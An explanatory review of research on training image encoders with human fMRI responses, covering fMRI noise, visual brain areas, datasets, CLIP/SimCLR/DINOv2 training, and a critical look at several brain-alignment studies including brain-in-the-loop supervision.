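# Training image encoders with human fMRI responses

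## Background: fMRI, higher visual areas and pre-trained image encoders

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other software can then classify, search or compare pictures using only their embeddings. Engineers train encoders on millions of images, often with captions or category labels. Some researchers also use recordings of human brain activity, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while people look at pictures. Training counts as brain-aligned when its loss, the number that training reduces, falls as the encoder better matches those recordings.

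Training image encoders on brain responses is attractive because people cope well with objects they have rarely seen, and their brain responses might carry some of the organisation that makes this possible. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied one version of the idea, brain-in-the-loop supervision, to CLIP, SimCLR and DINOv2, three widely used families of encoder. Such experiments are hard to judge without knowing how little information a single scan holds about a picture, and how much the encoders resemble the brain before being trained on it.

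### What the scanner measures

fMRI measures blood. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active they use more oxygen, and the local blood supply overcompensates. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the rise in blood flow at 30–50%, against a rise in oxygen use of 10–15%. The surplus flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which weakens the scanner's signal, and so the signal goes up. An fMRI response is this change in one voxel, one of the small volumes (two or three millimetres on a side) that make up a scan, while a person views an image.

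The fMRI response peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes about 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline, so responses to pictures shown a few seconds apart overlap. It is small, typically 0.6–0.8% of the baseline signal. Head movement, heartbeat and breathing also shift the signal. Breathing does so partly through carbon dioxide, which widens blood vessels across the whole brain.

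The usual remedy is to show the same picture again and average. If the noise is independent from one showing to the next, averaging over k showings keeps the part of the response that the picture causes and divides the variance of the noise by k. The share of the remaining variance that comes from the picture is then

noise ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / k)

No model can predict the noise from the picture, so this is the best score any model could reach. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, found an average ceiling of 36% in visual cortex after three showings. At that ceiling, a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.60 with the data. Using the formula to work back from that figure gives a ceiling of about 16% for a single showing and about 87% for 35.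 The numbers will differ for other scanners and designs, but most of the variation in one voxel's response to a single showing is noise.

*Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* states the assumption behind this calculation, that the measured signal is a fixed response plus Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. In practice, responses are not quite fixed. Allen and colleagues found that brain activity differs between pictures people recognise and pictures they take to be new, mainly in frontal and parietal cortex, so a third showing is not an exact repeat of the first.

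A more basic worry is that the fMRI signal may not track oxygen use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use directly in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant fMRI response, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This probably matters less for picture viewing, because the mismatches were most common in the default mode network, which is outside the visual system, and the tasks were mental arithmetic and autobiographical memory. Taken as a whole, regions with a positive fMRI response did use more oxygen.

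### From V1 to the higher visual areas

Visual signals reach the cortex at V1, at the back of the head, where neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. From V1 through V2 and V3 to V4, neurons cover larger parts of the field and respond to more abstract properties. Further along come the higher visual areas, which respond to objects, faces, bodies or scenes. Three of them supply most of the training data in this field:

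- the lateral occipital complex (LOC) responds to objects and their shapes;
- the fusiform face area (FFA) responds to faces;
- the parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds to scenes, such as rooms and streets.

The borders differ from person to person, so experimenters locate the areas in each brain with a separate scan. Horikawa and Kamitani (2017), in *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features*, showed people intact and scrambled pictures in 15-second blocks. They defined the LOC as the voxels that responded significantly more to intact objects than to scrambled pictures, and used the same test with faces and with scenes to define the FFA and the PPA. This definition is fairly generous, because a voxel that responds more to any recognisable picture than to a scrambled one could pass all three tests. A stricter test for the FFA would compare faces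 with other objects. Sizes also vary a good deal, with the FFA ranging from 980 to 2,874 voxels in the three people whose scans Chen and colleagues used.

Face-selective regions also respond to things other than faces. Luo, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Mapping with Dense Features*, took the 100 photographs that most strongly activated each kind of region in four people. They used a model of the brain responses to mark the part of each photograph that accounted for the response, then used CLIP to find which of five labels (faces, places, bodies, words, food) fitted that part best. The best label was "places" for 75–89% of the photographs for place-selective regions, but "faces" for only 40–54% for face-selective regions, with bodies and food making up most of the rest. Some of this mix of labels may come from errors in the model and the labelling.

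### The recordings

Two groups collected most of the data. Yukiyasu Kamitani's laboratory in Kyoto recorded responses to pictures of single objects from ImageNet, a large labelled image database. Horikawa and Kamitani published the first set, GOD (generic object decoding). *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* added a second, DIR, in which fewer people saw the same natural images more times. The other group, Allen and colleagues, built the Natural Scenes Dataset with photographs from the COCO collection, most of which contain several objects.

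| | GOD | DIR | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Main images per person | 1,200 (150 categories × 8) | the same 1,200 | 9,000–10,000 |
| Showings of each | 1 | 5 | up to 3 |
| Separate test images | 50, from 50 other categories | the same 50 | none (1,000 images shared between people) |
| Showings of each test image | 35 | 24 | – |
| Time per image | 9 s | 8 s | 3 s, then a 1 s gap |
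| Magnetic field | 3 tesla | 3 tesla | 7 tesla |
| Voxel size | 3 mm | 2 mm | 1.8 mm |

Horikawa and Kamitani wanted to identify, from brain activity, objects in categories that their decoder had never trained on, so none of GOD's 50 test categories appears among its 150 training categories. This makes the data convenient for testing generalisation, but the training set is small. Each training picture appeared once in GOD, and the 6,000 training samples in DIR come from five passes over the same 1,200 pictures, which reduces the noise but adds no new objects.

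The Natural Scenes Dataset has far more pictures and was recorded with a stronger magnet, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Allen and colleagues screened 14 people, kept the eight with the best data, and scanned them in 30 to 40 sessions over a year. A new picture appeared every four seconds, so responses to successive pictures overlapped heavily, and the team had to fit a statistical model to estimate each voxel's response on each trial. Four of the eight people did not finish all the sessions, so only 515 of the 1,000 shared images were seen the full three times by everyone, according to *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*.

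### How CLIP, SimCLR and DINOv2 learn

All the encoders that Chen and colleagues used are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and process them together. The large pre-trained part of such a network is its backbone, which later training may update or leave frozen. The three families of encoders differ in the task used to pre-train the backbone.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. One network embeds the image and another embeds the text. For a batch of N pairs, training computes the similarity s between every image and every caption, and the loss for image i is

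−log [ exp(s(image i, caption i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(image i, caption j)/τ) ]

where j runs over all N captions in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. A matching loss runs from captions to images. The number falls when an image sits close to its own caption and far from the other N − 1. Two very different photographs of wolves end up near each other because people describe them in similar words.

SimCLR, a method from Google, uses almost the same formula without any text. Training makes two altered views of each image by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. These two views take the place of the image and its caption, and views of the other images in the batch serve as the wrong answers. The embedding retains whatever stays constant under those alterations. The loss does not directly link two photographs of different wolves, and it pushes their embeddings apart if both are in the same batch.

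Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions, labels or negative examples. The method uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Both receive crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student's weights so that its output matches the teacher's. The method is called self-distillation because the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. A second task hides some patches of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches.

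An "unseen" category is one that researchers left out of brain-aligned training. The backbone's pre-training data may well have included it, and CLIP's web-scale data almost certainly did if the category is a common object.

### Comparing a brain with a network

For each picture, fMRI records a few thousand voxel responses from a brain region, and an encoder outputs several hundred numbers. The voxels have no obvious correspondence to the encoder's outputs. Researchers address this in two ways.

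An encoding model predicts each voxel's response from the embedding. The standard tool is ridge regression. Let X hold the embeddings of n images (n rows, d columns) and Y the responses of m voxels to the same images (n rows, m columns). The regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ penalises large weights and so limits overfitting. Researchers then predict responses to images held back from the fit, and report either the correlation with the real responses or R², the share of variance the predictions explain. This is one kind of brain alignment score.

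The other kind skips the mapping and compares geometry. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) lists the distance between every pair of items, often computed as one minus the correlation between their two response patterns. Take three pictures: two portraits and a kitchen. An RDM for the FFA might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Portrait A | Portrait B | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
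| Portrait A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Portrait B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the three numbers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 are informative. An encoder that gives 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for the same pairs ranks them in the same order, so its rank correlation with the FFA is 1. Another encoder relies on colour and gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Its second distance is small because portrait A and the kitchen both have warm light, and its rank correlation with the FFA is −0.5. With 150 categories there are 11,175 such distances.

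In the Natural Scenes Dataset, Allen and colleagues found that RDMs from ventral temporal cortex, which contains the FFA and PPA, follow the categories of the pictured objects much more closely than RDMs from early visual areas do. In the rear part of ventral temporal cortex, the representations form a gradient from people to animals to inanimate things. They caution that the grouping could come from visual features that happen to go with a category, which matters for any claim about transferring "concepts" from brains. They also found that RDMs from different regions of one person resemble each other partly because the regions share noise, and they suggest comparing regions across separate trials to fix this.

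### Three ways to put brain data into a loss

Either comparison can be used to train the image encoder if the gradient, which specifies how to change each weight, passes back into the encoder. A third option borrows from CLIP.

**Voxel prediction** trains the encoder and W together to minimize the squared error between real and predicted responses. An encoding model uses the same loss but trains only W. Allen and colleagues trained a network called GNet from scratch this way, on responses from V1 to V4. GNet predicted poorly when trained on a few thousand trials. With all of one person's data it predicted about as well as AlexNet, an older network trained on object labels, and with several people's data it did modestly better. Starting from a pre-trained backbone requires much less data, but W can then account for much of the improvement while the backbone hardly changes. For an embedding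 of 768 numbers and 5,000 voxels, W alone has 3.8 million weights.

When an encoder is trained to match the brain's RDM, the loss is the difference between the brain's table of distances and the encoder's, for example the sum of squared differences over all pairs. There is no W to adjust, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the embeddings. The drawbacks are that noise affects every distance and that the loss carries no information about how each voxel responded. Brain-in-the-loop supervision, which matches a model's concept structure to fMRI, is a related approach.

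One approach embeds images and brain responses in a shared space. A second network embeds the brain response, and a CLIP-style loss pulls each image towards its own response and away from responses to other images, so the response takes the place of CLIP's caption. Many systems of this type keep the image encoder fixed. *MindSimulator* (2025), for instance, uses CLIP's image encoder and trains only the network that processes the fMRI data. Because this doesn't change how CLIP represents images, it isn't evidence that brain data can improve an image encoder.

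### How close encoders come with no brain training

In a 2022 preprint, Aria Wang, Kendrick Kay and colleagues reported that vision models trained with natural language predicted responses in higher visual cortex better than those trained without it, and CLIP became the usual backbone for encoding models.

Later comparisons show less of an advantage for CLIP. In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang, Gee and Shi fitted encoding models to three people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using vision transformers of the same size with different training. CLIP reached an average R² of 0.131 and DINOv2 0.128. SimCLR was not tested, but MoCo v3, which also learns by matching two views of an image, scored 0.127. SAM, a network trained to outline objects, scored 0.111 and was furthest behind in face and body areas. Noise in the fMRI data limits how high these scores can be. Yang and colleagues scored predictions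 on single showings and did not divide by the noise ceiling, which is about 0.16 for a typical voxel in this dataset by the arithmetic above. The comparison is rough, since the two averages cover different voxels and people, but it suggests there is not much room for improvement.

In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on a small set of skin-lesion photographs. DINOv2's score fell from 0.128 to 0.085 and CLIP's from 0.131 to 0.115, so further training can change an encoder's match to the brain a lot even when it uses no brain data.

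Comparing off-the-shelf encoders cannot isolate what produces their match with the brain, because they differ in too many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and varied one factor at a time.

- **Model size.** With the same training, the average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.096 for the smallest of four models (21 million parameters) to 0.107 for the largest (1.1 billion). The gain was greater in higher-level regions than in V1 and V2.
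- **Amount of training.** Training roughly tripled the score of a 7-billion-parameter model. Half the final score was there after about 2% of the training, some 800 million images. Early visual areas reached their halfway point first and prefrontal regions last.
- **Image type.** Three models trained on 10 million images each: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three improved with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best in every region. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether the reason is meaning or simpler statistics such as natural colour and texture. The test pictures were also everyday photographs, which favours that model.

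The evidence on model size is mixed. Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend in DINOv2, where R² fell from 0.128 for the base model to 0.123 for the giant model. This may be partly because Meta distilled the smaller DINOv2 models from the giant one rather than training them independently. The effect is small in both cases.

Encoders with near-equal brain alignment scores can also rely on quite different image features. Luo and colleagues built encoding models on frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text. All three predicted voxels about equally well, with the two language-trained encoders slightly ahead. They then mapped which parts of each picture drove the predictions. For a food-selective region and a photograph of a pizza, the DINOv2 map left out the toppings, so colour and texture may have counted for more than the dish. For face regions, the DINOv2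 map relied less on eyes, nose and mouth. These examples are a handful of pictures judged by eye, but in a numerical comparison over 100 images per region, the CLIP and SigLIP maps also resembled each other more than either resembled DINOv2's. A higher score after brain-aligned training therefore does not by itself show which features changed.

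## Earlier experiments: weighted examples, brain-mediated features and LOC-shaped vectors

Brain data can influence a vision system without changing the network that supplies its features. Three experiments that first appeared between 2017 and 2024 kept a pre-trained network frozen, or used no network at all, and then used fMRI responses in a classifier's loss, in a layer of predicted brain responses, or in a small network that compresses embeddings.

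### Weighting each photograph by its brain response

Some training pictures are better examples of their category than others, and brain scans might help identify them. In *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018) tried this with existing scans from the Gallant laboratory at Berkeley. One adult in a 3-tesla scanner had viewed 1,386 colour photographs of natural scenes. The scans had 3,569 voxels in thirteen labelled visual regions, but the experiment used only the 1,427 in seven higher visual areas, because the task was to recognise object categories. The seven areas include the FFA, the PPA and the extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds to bodies.

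The task was to answer four yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph shows a human, an animal, a building or food. For each question the team trained two support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups with as wide a margin as possible.

The first classifier used only the voxel responses. The team converted its output to a probability and used that as each photograph's weight c, between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the brain response looks like a typical response to the category. The team split the photographs into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so no classifier scored a photograph it had trained on.

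The second classifier worked from image features and never received a voxel. Its usual loss for one photograph is

max(0, 1 − z), with z = y · f(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's output and y is +1 if the photograph shows a human and −1 if it does not. The loss is zero once the output is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. The brain-weighted version is

(1 + c) · max(0, 1 − z)

For a photograph of a person with z = 0.4, the usual loss is 0.6. The loss rises to 1.14 with c = 0.9 but only to 0.66 with c = 0.1, so training puts more weight on correcting the error on the photograph with the more typical brain response. Only 646 photographs, each with a single clear category, received a weight. For the rest, such as photographs of a person with a pet, c was 0, which left the loss unchanged. The classifier needs brain data only during training.

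The baseline was the same classifier with the unweighted loss. With weights from all seven areas, accuracy was higher than the baseline in all four categories (p < 0.01 for each, one-tailed test over 20 runs). The runs came from four random splits of the photographs, with five choices of negative examples for each split. Because the runs share much of their data, the p-values are probably too low.

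Fong and colleagues ran every experiment on two kinds of image features: HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which counts edge directions in each small square of an image and involves no learning, and the 1,000 outputs of AlexNet, pre-trained on ImageNet. HOG gained much more from the brain weights. They had expected this, reasoning that a better decision boundary can make up for weak features, and they suggest that AlexNet's features already contain some of the information in the brain weights. If so, stronger encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 should gain even less. Both kinds of features were computed from small greyscale copies of the photographs with noise added. AlexNet had trained on clean colour images, so even its modest gain may not carry over to normal use.

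The team then repeated the experiment with all 127 combinations of the seven areas. Each area appears in 64 of them. For humans, with HOG features, 63 of the 64 combinations that included the EBA beat the average of all 127. Compared with a million random draws of 64 combinations, those including the EBA did unusually well for humans and animals, and those including the PPA did unusually well for buildings and foods. The food result is surprising because the PPA responds to scenes. The food set had only 59 photographs, and the PPA may have helped mainly by identifying what was not food.

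These regional differences may not be good evidence that the brain data mattered. A region that distinguishes humans well gives weights near 1 for humans and near 0 for everything else, so its weights are nearly the same as the category labels. The EBA could have performed best because its weights matched the labels most closely.

Extra weight of any kind might also have helped. In a support vector machine, the setting C determines how much errors count against a simple boundary, and multiplying a photograph's loss by 1 + c is the same as raising C for that photograph. The team fixed C at 1 for every run without tuning it. If 1 was too low for these features, larger penalties would have raised accuracy even if they had not come from brain data. A comparison with the unweighted loss cannot separate these explanations. One useful control would have been to set c to 1 for every photograph of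 a human and 0 for the rest, which uses only the labels. Another would have been to shuffle the weights among photographs.

The meaning of the weight is also uncertain. In their preprint of *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2017) took a strong response as a sign that people recognise the picture easily. In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that a large weight may only mean a response typical of the category, and that a claim about ease of recognition would need data on how well people recognise the pictures. They did notice that photographs with large weights tended to show one dominant object, which is probably also what someone picking good examples by eye would choose.

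The method reduces more than a thousand voxel responses to one number per photograph, which discards nearly everything the scan recorded about how objects relate to each other. It changes the classifier's decision boundary but not the image features.

### Passing features through predicted brain responses

Weighting examples requires scans of people looking at the training pictures for each new task. Nishida, Nakano and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to the earlier work in *Brain-Mediated Transfer Learning of Convolutional Neural Networks*, and added that networks already recognised objects very well. They wanted a method that could reuse one set of scans for many tasks, including tasks about what people feel and do.

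Transfer learning usually means taking features from a pre-trained network and fitting a simple model from them to new labels. Nishida and colleagues put a simulated brain in between:

1. Two frozen networks, VGG-16 for images and SoundNet for audio, turn each second of a video into features.
2. A ridge regression, fitted separately for each person, predicts the response of every voxel in the cortex from the features three to six seconds earlier. The delay allows for the slow blood response.
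3. An optional regression adjusts each prediction using the responses of 2,000 well-predicted voxels over the previous three seconds.
4. A last regression goes from the predicted responses to the labels for the task.

Only steps 2 and 3 need fMRI data. Once fitted, those regressions convert the features of any video into predicted responses, so training and using the last regression for a new task requires no scanning. The predictions were rough. The best version had a correlation of 0.108 with the measured responses, averaged over the whole cortex and all participants.

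The videos were Japanese advertisements. Forty people watched web ads in the scanner and 28 watched television ads. The labels for the web ads were written descriptions of each scene (converted to word vectors), ratings on 30 impressions, the share of viewers who clicked, and the share who watched to the end. For the television ads, the label was how many people named the ad as a favourite. The table compares the best version of brain-mediated transfer with the best version of ordinary transfer, and with decoding the labels from real scans. Higher scores are better.

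| Task | Brain-mediated transfer | Ordinary transfer | Decoding from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene descriptions | 0.546 | 0.537 | 0.396 |
| Impression ratings | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.349 |
| Click rate | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.287 |
| View completion | 0.444 | 0.303 | 0.468 |
| Favourite television ads | 0.387 | 0.365 | – |

Brain-mediated transfer predicted descriptions, impressions and favourites slightly but significantly better than ordinary transfer, and view completion much better. The difference for click rate was not significant (p = 0.246). Nishida and colleagues point out that real scans also predicted clicks poorly, so there was little to gain from using brain responses to predict them.

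The favourites task best tests whether the regressions from features to voxels can be reused on new material, because none of its 2,032 ads were among the 420 that people had watched in the scanner. The lead also persisted as the team added training data, until both methods levelled off, so it was not just a benefit of having few examples.

It is less clear why the method works. Every step after the two networks is linear, so together those steps amount to a single linear map. The predicted brain responses therefore contain no information about a video that the network features lack, and an ordinary regression with the same features and time window could, in principle, arrive at the same answer. The brain data can still steer the regression towards features that drive the cortex and away from those that don't, which is useful when labels are scarce or noisy. The predictions also leave out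 most of the scanner noise, which would explain how they could beat real responses by a wide margin on scene descriptions.

But the two methods used different time windows. Nishida and colleagues recognized that the delays in their model might give it an unfair advantage, so they also tested ordinary transfer with three seconds of features (the current second and one on either side). Brain-mediated transfer draws on six seconds, from three before to two after, because of the delays in steps 2 and 4, and the optional step 3 reaches back further. Going from one second to three raised ordinary transfer's view-completion score from 0.245 to 0.303, so the remaining difference in window length could matter. Pooling over more seconds should help predict view completion, which is a single number per ad, copied to every second of it. But click rate is also a single number per ad, and the wider window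 produced no lead there.

Brain-mediated transfer was also scored on the mean estimate from all participants' models, while ordinary transfer had no such group to average over. Combining many imperfect predictors usually improves the result, which could account for the small gains on descriptions and impressions (0.009 and 0.016). Running the same chain with shuffled brain responses would keep the window and the averaging and remove only the match between videos and brains.

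The hardest result to dismiss is view completion, where real scans did best, at 0.468 against 0.303 for network features. This suggests that the brain responses contained information about whether people keep watching that was harder to extract from the features. But the test set was 1,200 seconds of ads, most of them 15 or 30 seconds long. That is roughly 40 to 80 ads, each with one completion rate, so the lead could shrink in a larger test.

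Nishida and colleagues also looked at differences between people. Each participant's model gives its own estimate of what a scene contains, and these estimates tended to vary more for scenes that annotators described in more varied ways. The correlation was 0.228 when the estimates came from real scans and somewhat higher when they came from predicted responses. They interpret this as a sign that the models capture individual perception. The correlation doesn't establish that, because an ambiguous scene would spread out both the estimates and the descriptions even if no model matched its own participant.

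### Reshaping vectors to match the LOC

Vafaei, Fukuma and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-grounding of semantic vectors improves neural decoding of visual stimuli*, directly used the pattern of similarities between brain responses to different objects, which neither of the previous two methods does. They wanted to improve brain decoding, in which a model works out what a person is looking at from their brain activity. A decoder usually learns to convert a brain response into a pre-trained vector for the picture, such as its CLIP embedding. The researchers reasoned that this would be easier if the vectors were organised more like brain responses. *Communications Biology* published the paper in January 2026, with "brain-aligning" in place of "brain-grounding" in its title, according to Yanagisawa Lab's notice *Vafaei's paper has been published in Communications Biology* (2026).

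The team reshaped the vectors with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. The middle layer had half as many numbers as the original vector, and after training, its values became the new vector for the picture. The team did this for CLIP's image embeddings, keeping CLIP frozen, and for GloVe vectors, which represent the name of a category by how often words occur together in text.

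For a batch of m items the loss is

(1/m) Σ [ α (y − y′)² + (1 − α)(S_latent − S_brain)² ]

Here y is the original vector and y′ is its reconstruction. S_latent and S_brain are tables of the cosine similarity between every pair of items in the middle layer and the LOC, respectively. They are like RDMs, but contain similarities instead of distances. The α term preserves the information in the original vector, and the other term makes the geometry of the middle layer more like that of the LOC.

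Vafaei and colleagues balanced the reconstruction and brain terms with a setting α, which they set to 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. At α = 0.0001, the brain term has 9,999 times the weight of the reconstruction term. At α = 1, the same autoencoder is trained without brain data. This version is a better control than the untouched vectors, because compression alone can make a vector easier or harder to decode.

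The fMRI responses came from the GOD dataset. To build vectors for decoding participant A, Vafaei and colleagues averaged the LOC similarity tables of the other four participants. Including A's own table could have leaked noise and personal quirks from A's scans into the vectors, and A's decoder might then have done better for reasons unrelated to the objects. Averaging cancels some of the noise in each table, and it works without matching voxels between brains because every table has the same categories in its rows and columns.

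With the new vectors as targets, the team trained linear decoders on each participant's responses to the training pictures and tested them on the 50 held-out categories. They measured accuracy in three ways:

- **Correlation within each vector.** For each picture, this compares the whole predicted vector with the true one. It was highest at α = 0.001 and 0.0001, significantly above both the original vectors and the α = 1 vectors (p < 0.01). This held for CLIP and GloVe, and also when people imagined the pictures instead of seeing them.
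- **Correlation within each dimension.** This takes one number in the vector and asks how well its predicted values follow its true values from picture to picture. For pictures that people saw, it rose above the original vectors with strong brain weighting. For imagined pictures it did not change significantly.
- **Identification.** Here the predicted vector has to be closer to the right category than to thousands of other ImageNet categories. The choice of α made no significant difference, for CLIP (p = 0.056 for pictures people saw) or for GloVe (p = 0.56).

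On held-out categories, the decoders matched their new targets better, but Vafaei and colleagues found no reliable improvement in telling one category from another. Both results are possible because the targets also changed. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a decoder's prediction for a picture of a goldfish correlates 0.5 with the true goldfish vector and 0.3 with a typical wrong one. If all the vectors are reshaped to resemble each other more, the two correlations might rise to 0.90 and 0.85. The prediction then matches its target better, but the goldfish is no easier to identify. Vafaei and colleagues found that every score beat a shuffled baseline, which shows that the decoders worked but not that they had improved. With five participants, the identification test could also have missed a modest gain.

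The vectors transferred to other methods of recording brain activity. The team tested them on three people scanned with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of neural activity, and on four epilepsy patients with electrodes on the brain's surface. Within-vector correlations rose in both groups. The MEG identification results show why the α = 1 control, which uses the autoencoder alone, is useful. With CLIP, the autoencoder alone made identification worse than with the original vectors, and adding the brain term reversed the loss. That would look like a gain if compared only with α = 1. With GloVe, the autoencoder alone improved identification, and α = 0.01 and 0.001 improved it further, the clearest benefit from the brain term in the MEG data. For the electrodes, identification was better at α = 0.0001 than with the original vectors, but the team pooled the four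 patients into one dataset, so it is unclear how consistent the effect was between people.

None of this shows better vision, because a decoder's score can go up when the vectors become easier to predict from brain activity, even if they become less useful for recognising pictures. In an extreme case, a vector might record only whether something is alive. A decoder could probably predict it well from the LOC, but the vector would be useless for telling a goldfish from a spaniel. The same caution applies to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which reported up to 21% better image retrieval from brain signals after switching to encoders aligned with human perception.

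One measurement by Vafaei and colleagues comes closer to testing vision because it involves no decoding. For each number in the CLIP-based vectors, they compared how much it varied between 19,933 ImageNet categories with how much it varied among eight images of the same category. This ratio was significantly higher in the brain-shaped vectors than in the originals, so the individual numbers separated categories better, including many categories with no fMRI data. But the ratio is calculated separately for each number, so a vector whose numbers all reflected the same distinction could score well while separating few categories overall. A direct test would classify new photographs using the original vectors, the α = 1 vectors and the brain-shaped ones, and compare the error rates. Vafaei and colleagues did not run this test because they were trying to improve decoding.

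## How brain-in-the-loop supervision works

Vafaei and colleagues reshaped CLIP's embeddings to make brain decoding easier. Jiaxuan Chen, Yu Qi, Yueming Wang and Gang Pan of Zhejiang University wanted to improve the embeddings so that pictures of related things would be closer together, including pictures nobody had viewed in a scanner. Their method, posted in May 2025 in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, treats pictures as the nodes of one graph and brain responses as the nodes of another. Training alternates between matching pictures to responses and making the distances around each picture and its matched response more similar.

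### The scans and the photographs

The brain data come from DIR, which has 6,000 responses from each of three people to 1,200 training pictures in 150 categories. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's responses, and they call this dependence on individual brains a key limitation.

Pooling the voxels of the LOC, FFA and PPA gave 7,103 voxels for the first person, 5,620 for the second and 5,633 for the third. Each region's share varies a lot between people. The FFA supplies 40% of the first person's voxels but only 17% of the third person's, while the LOC supplies two thirds of the third person's.

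The team's earlier work on reconstructing pictures from brain activity gives some support for using only these three regions. *Mind Artist* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared sets of regions in one person. CLIP picked the right category name out of 50 for 26% of the pictures reconstructed from the LOC, FFA and PPA, against 14% for V1 to V3 and 24% for the whole visual cortex. The test used 50 pictures, so the three regions beat V1 to V3 by six pictures and the whole visual cortex by one.

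The 2025 study added 206,848 photographs from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, all from the same 150 categories, or about 1,380 per category. At most 1,200 of them (0.6%) were shown to people in the scanner. The rest have no recorded brain responses, so the method pairs them with responses to other pictures with the same label. If dogs were a training category, a photograph of a terrier on a sofa could be paired with someone's response to a husky in the snow.

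Category labels determine which pictures and responses belong together. Chen and colleagues stress that the method has no task-specific loss such as classification, which is true in the sense that the network never has to name a category. But training still uses the labels, which could produce some of the same effects as the brain data.

The test set has 66,067 photographs from 50 other categories, with 275 to 2,115 in each. Training uses neither these photographs nor the brain responses to the 50 test pictures. But some test categories are much closer to the training categories than others. Chen, Qi and colleagues had tested a decoder named BrainSem on the same 50 pictures in *Bridging the Semantic Latent Space between Brain and Machine*. It tended to make mistakes on pictures whose CLIP embeddings were far from those of the training pictures.

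The 2025 study also reuses the data augmentation from BrainSem and *Mind Artist*. In the BrainSem version, a "virtual" response is a random mix of real responses to pictures from one category:

virtual response = λ₁x₁ + I₂λ₂x₂ + … + I_Kλ_Kx_K

Here x₁ to x_K are the real responses, the λs are random weights that add up to 1, and each I is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so about half of the responses drop out. Mixing reduces scanner noise by averaging, as repeated showings do. It also blurs the differences between pictures in the same category, which moves the virtual response towards the category average. The labels therefore affect the brain side of the training data as well as the image side.

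The augmentation made a clear difference to BrainSem, which had to identify the category of a test picture from brain activity. Chen and colleagues tested five people on 50 pictures each, 250 cases in all:

| Training data | Correct categories |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and responses | 18.8% (47 cases) |
| Extra photographs added | 20.4% (51) |
| Virtual responses added | 24.0% (60) |
| Both added | 25.6% (64) |

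Most of the gain came from the virtual responses. The added photographs accounted for four extra cases, which is a small difference, although it was in the same direction for the other network sizes tested.

### What training changes

In their supplement, Chen and colleagues list three parts that learn:

- **An image encoder.** In their usage this is a multilayer perceptron, a small network of fully connected layers. It takes an embedding from the backbone, passes it through 256 hidden units and outputs a new embedding.
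- **An fMRI encoder.** This is a transformer with 12 layers that turns voxel responses into an embedding.
- **A shared graph network.** Its three attention layers exchange information between the pictures and responses in a batch.

The team ran the method on eight backbones: two sizes of CLIP, and three sizes each of SimCLR and DINOv2 with weights trained by Meta. The backbone is not listed among the trained components, and all eight probably stayed frozen. The methods section describes the perceptron's input as "image embeddings", and the team explicitly froze CLIP in BrainSem.

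If only a perceptron added after the backbone is trained, the part of the model that processes pixels does not change. A perceptron with 256 hidden units that takes in and outputs an embedding of 768 numbers has about 0.4 million weights, compared with some 86 million in a base-size vision transformer. It can stretch some directions of the embedding space and shrink others, which can bring the embeddings of animals closer together and move them away from those of vehicles. But it can't recover details that the backbone has discarded, so two photographs with identical embeddings before training will still have identical embeddings afterward.

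This narrows the claim that brain-in-the-loop training can "transfer human conceptual structures to DNNs" (deep neural networks). Any improvement in recognising pictures must come from information that CLIP, SimCLR or DINOv2 had already extracted. Rearranging that information can still be useful, especially for a simple classifier trained on very few examples. It is more accurate to say that the training organises the vision model's output better than to say that it changes how the model processes images.

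The perceptron also compresses the embeddings, because its 256 hidden units limit its outputs to at most 256 independent directions, a third of the 768 that the embeddings allow. As with the autoencoder of Vafaei and colleagues, compression alone could change the results, so a comparison with the original embeddings may also reflect compression.

The fMRI encoder is far larger than the perceptron. Its width matches the size of the image embedding, and a standard 12-layer transformer with a width of 768 has about 85 million weights. The encoder trains on only 6,000 real responses, plus whatever variety the random mixing adds.

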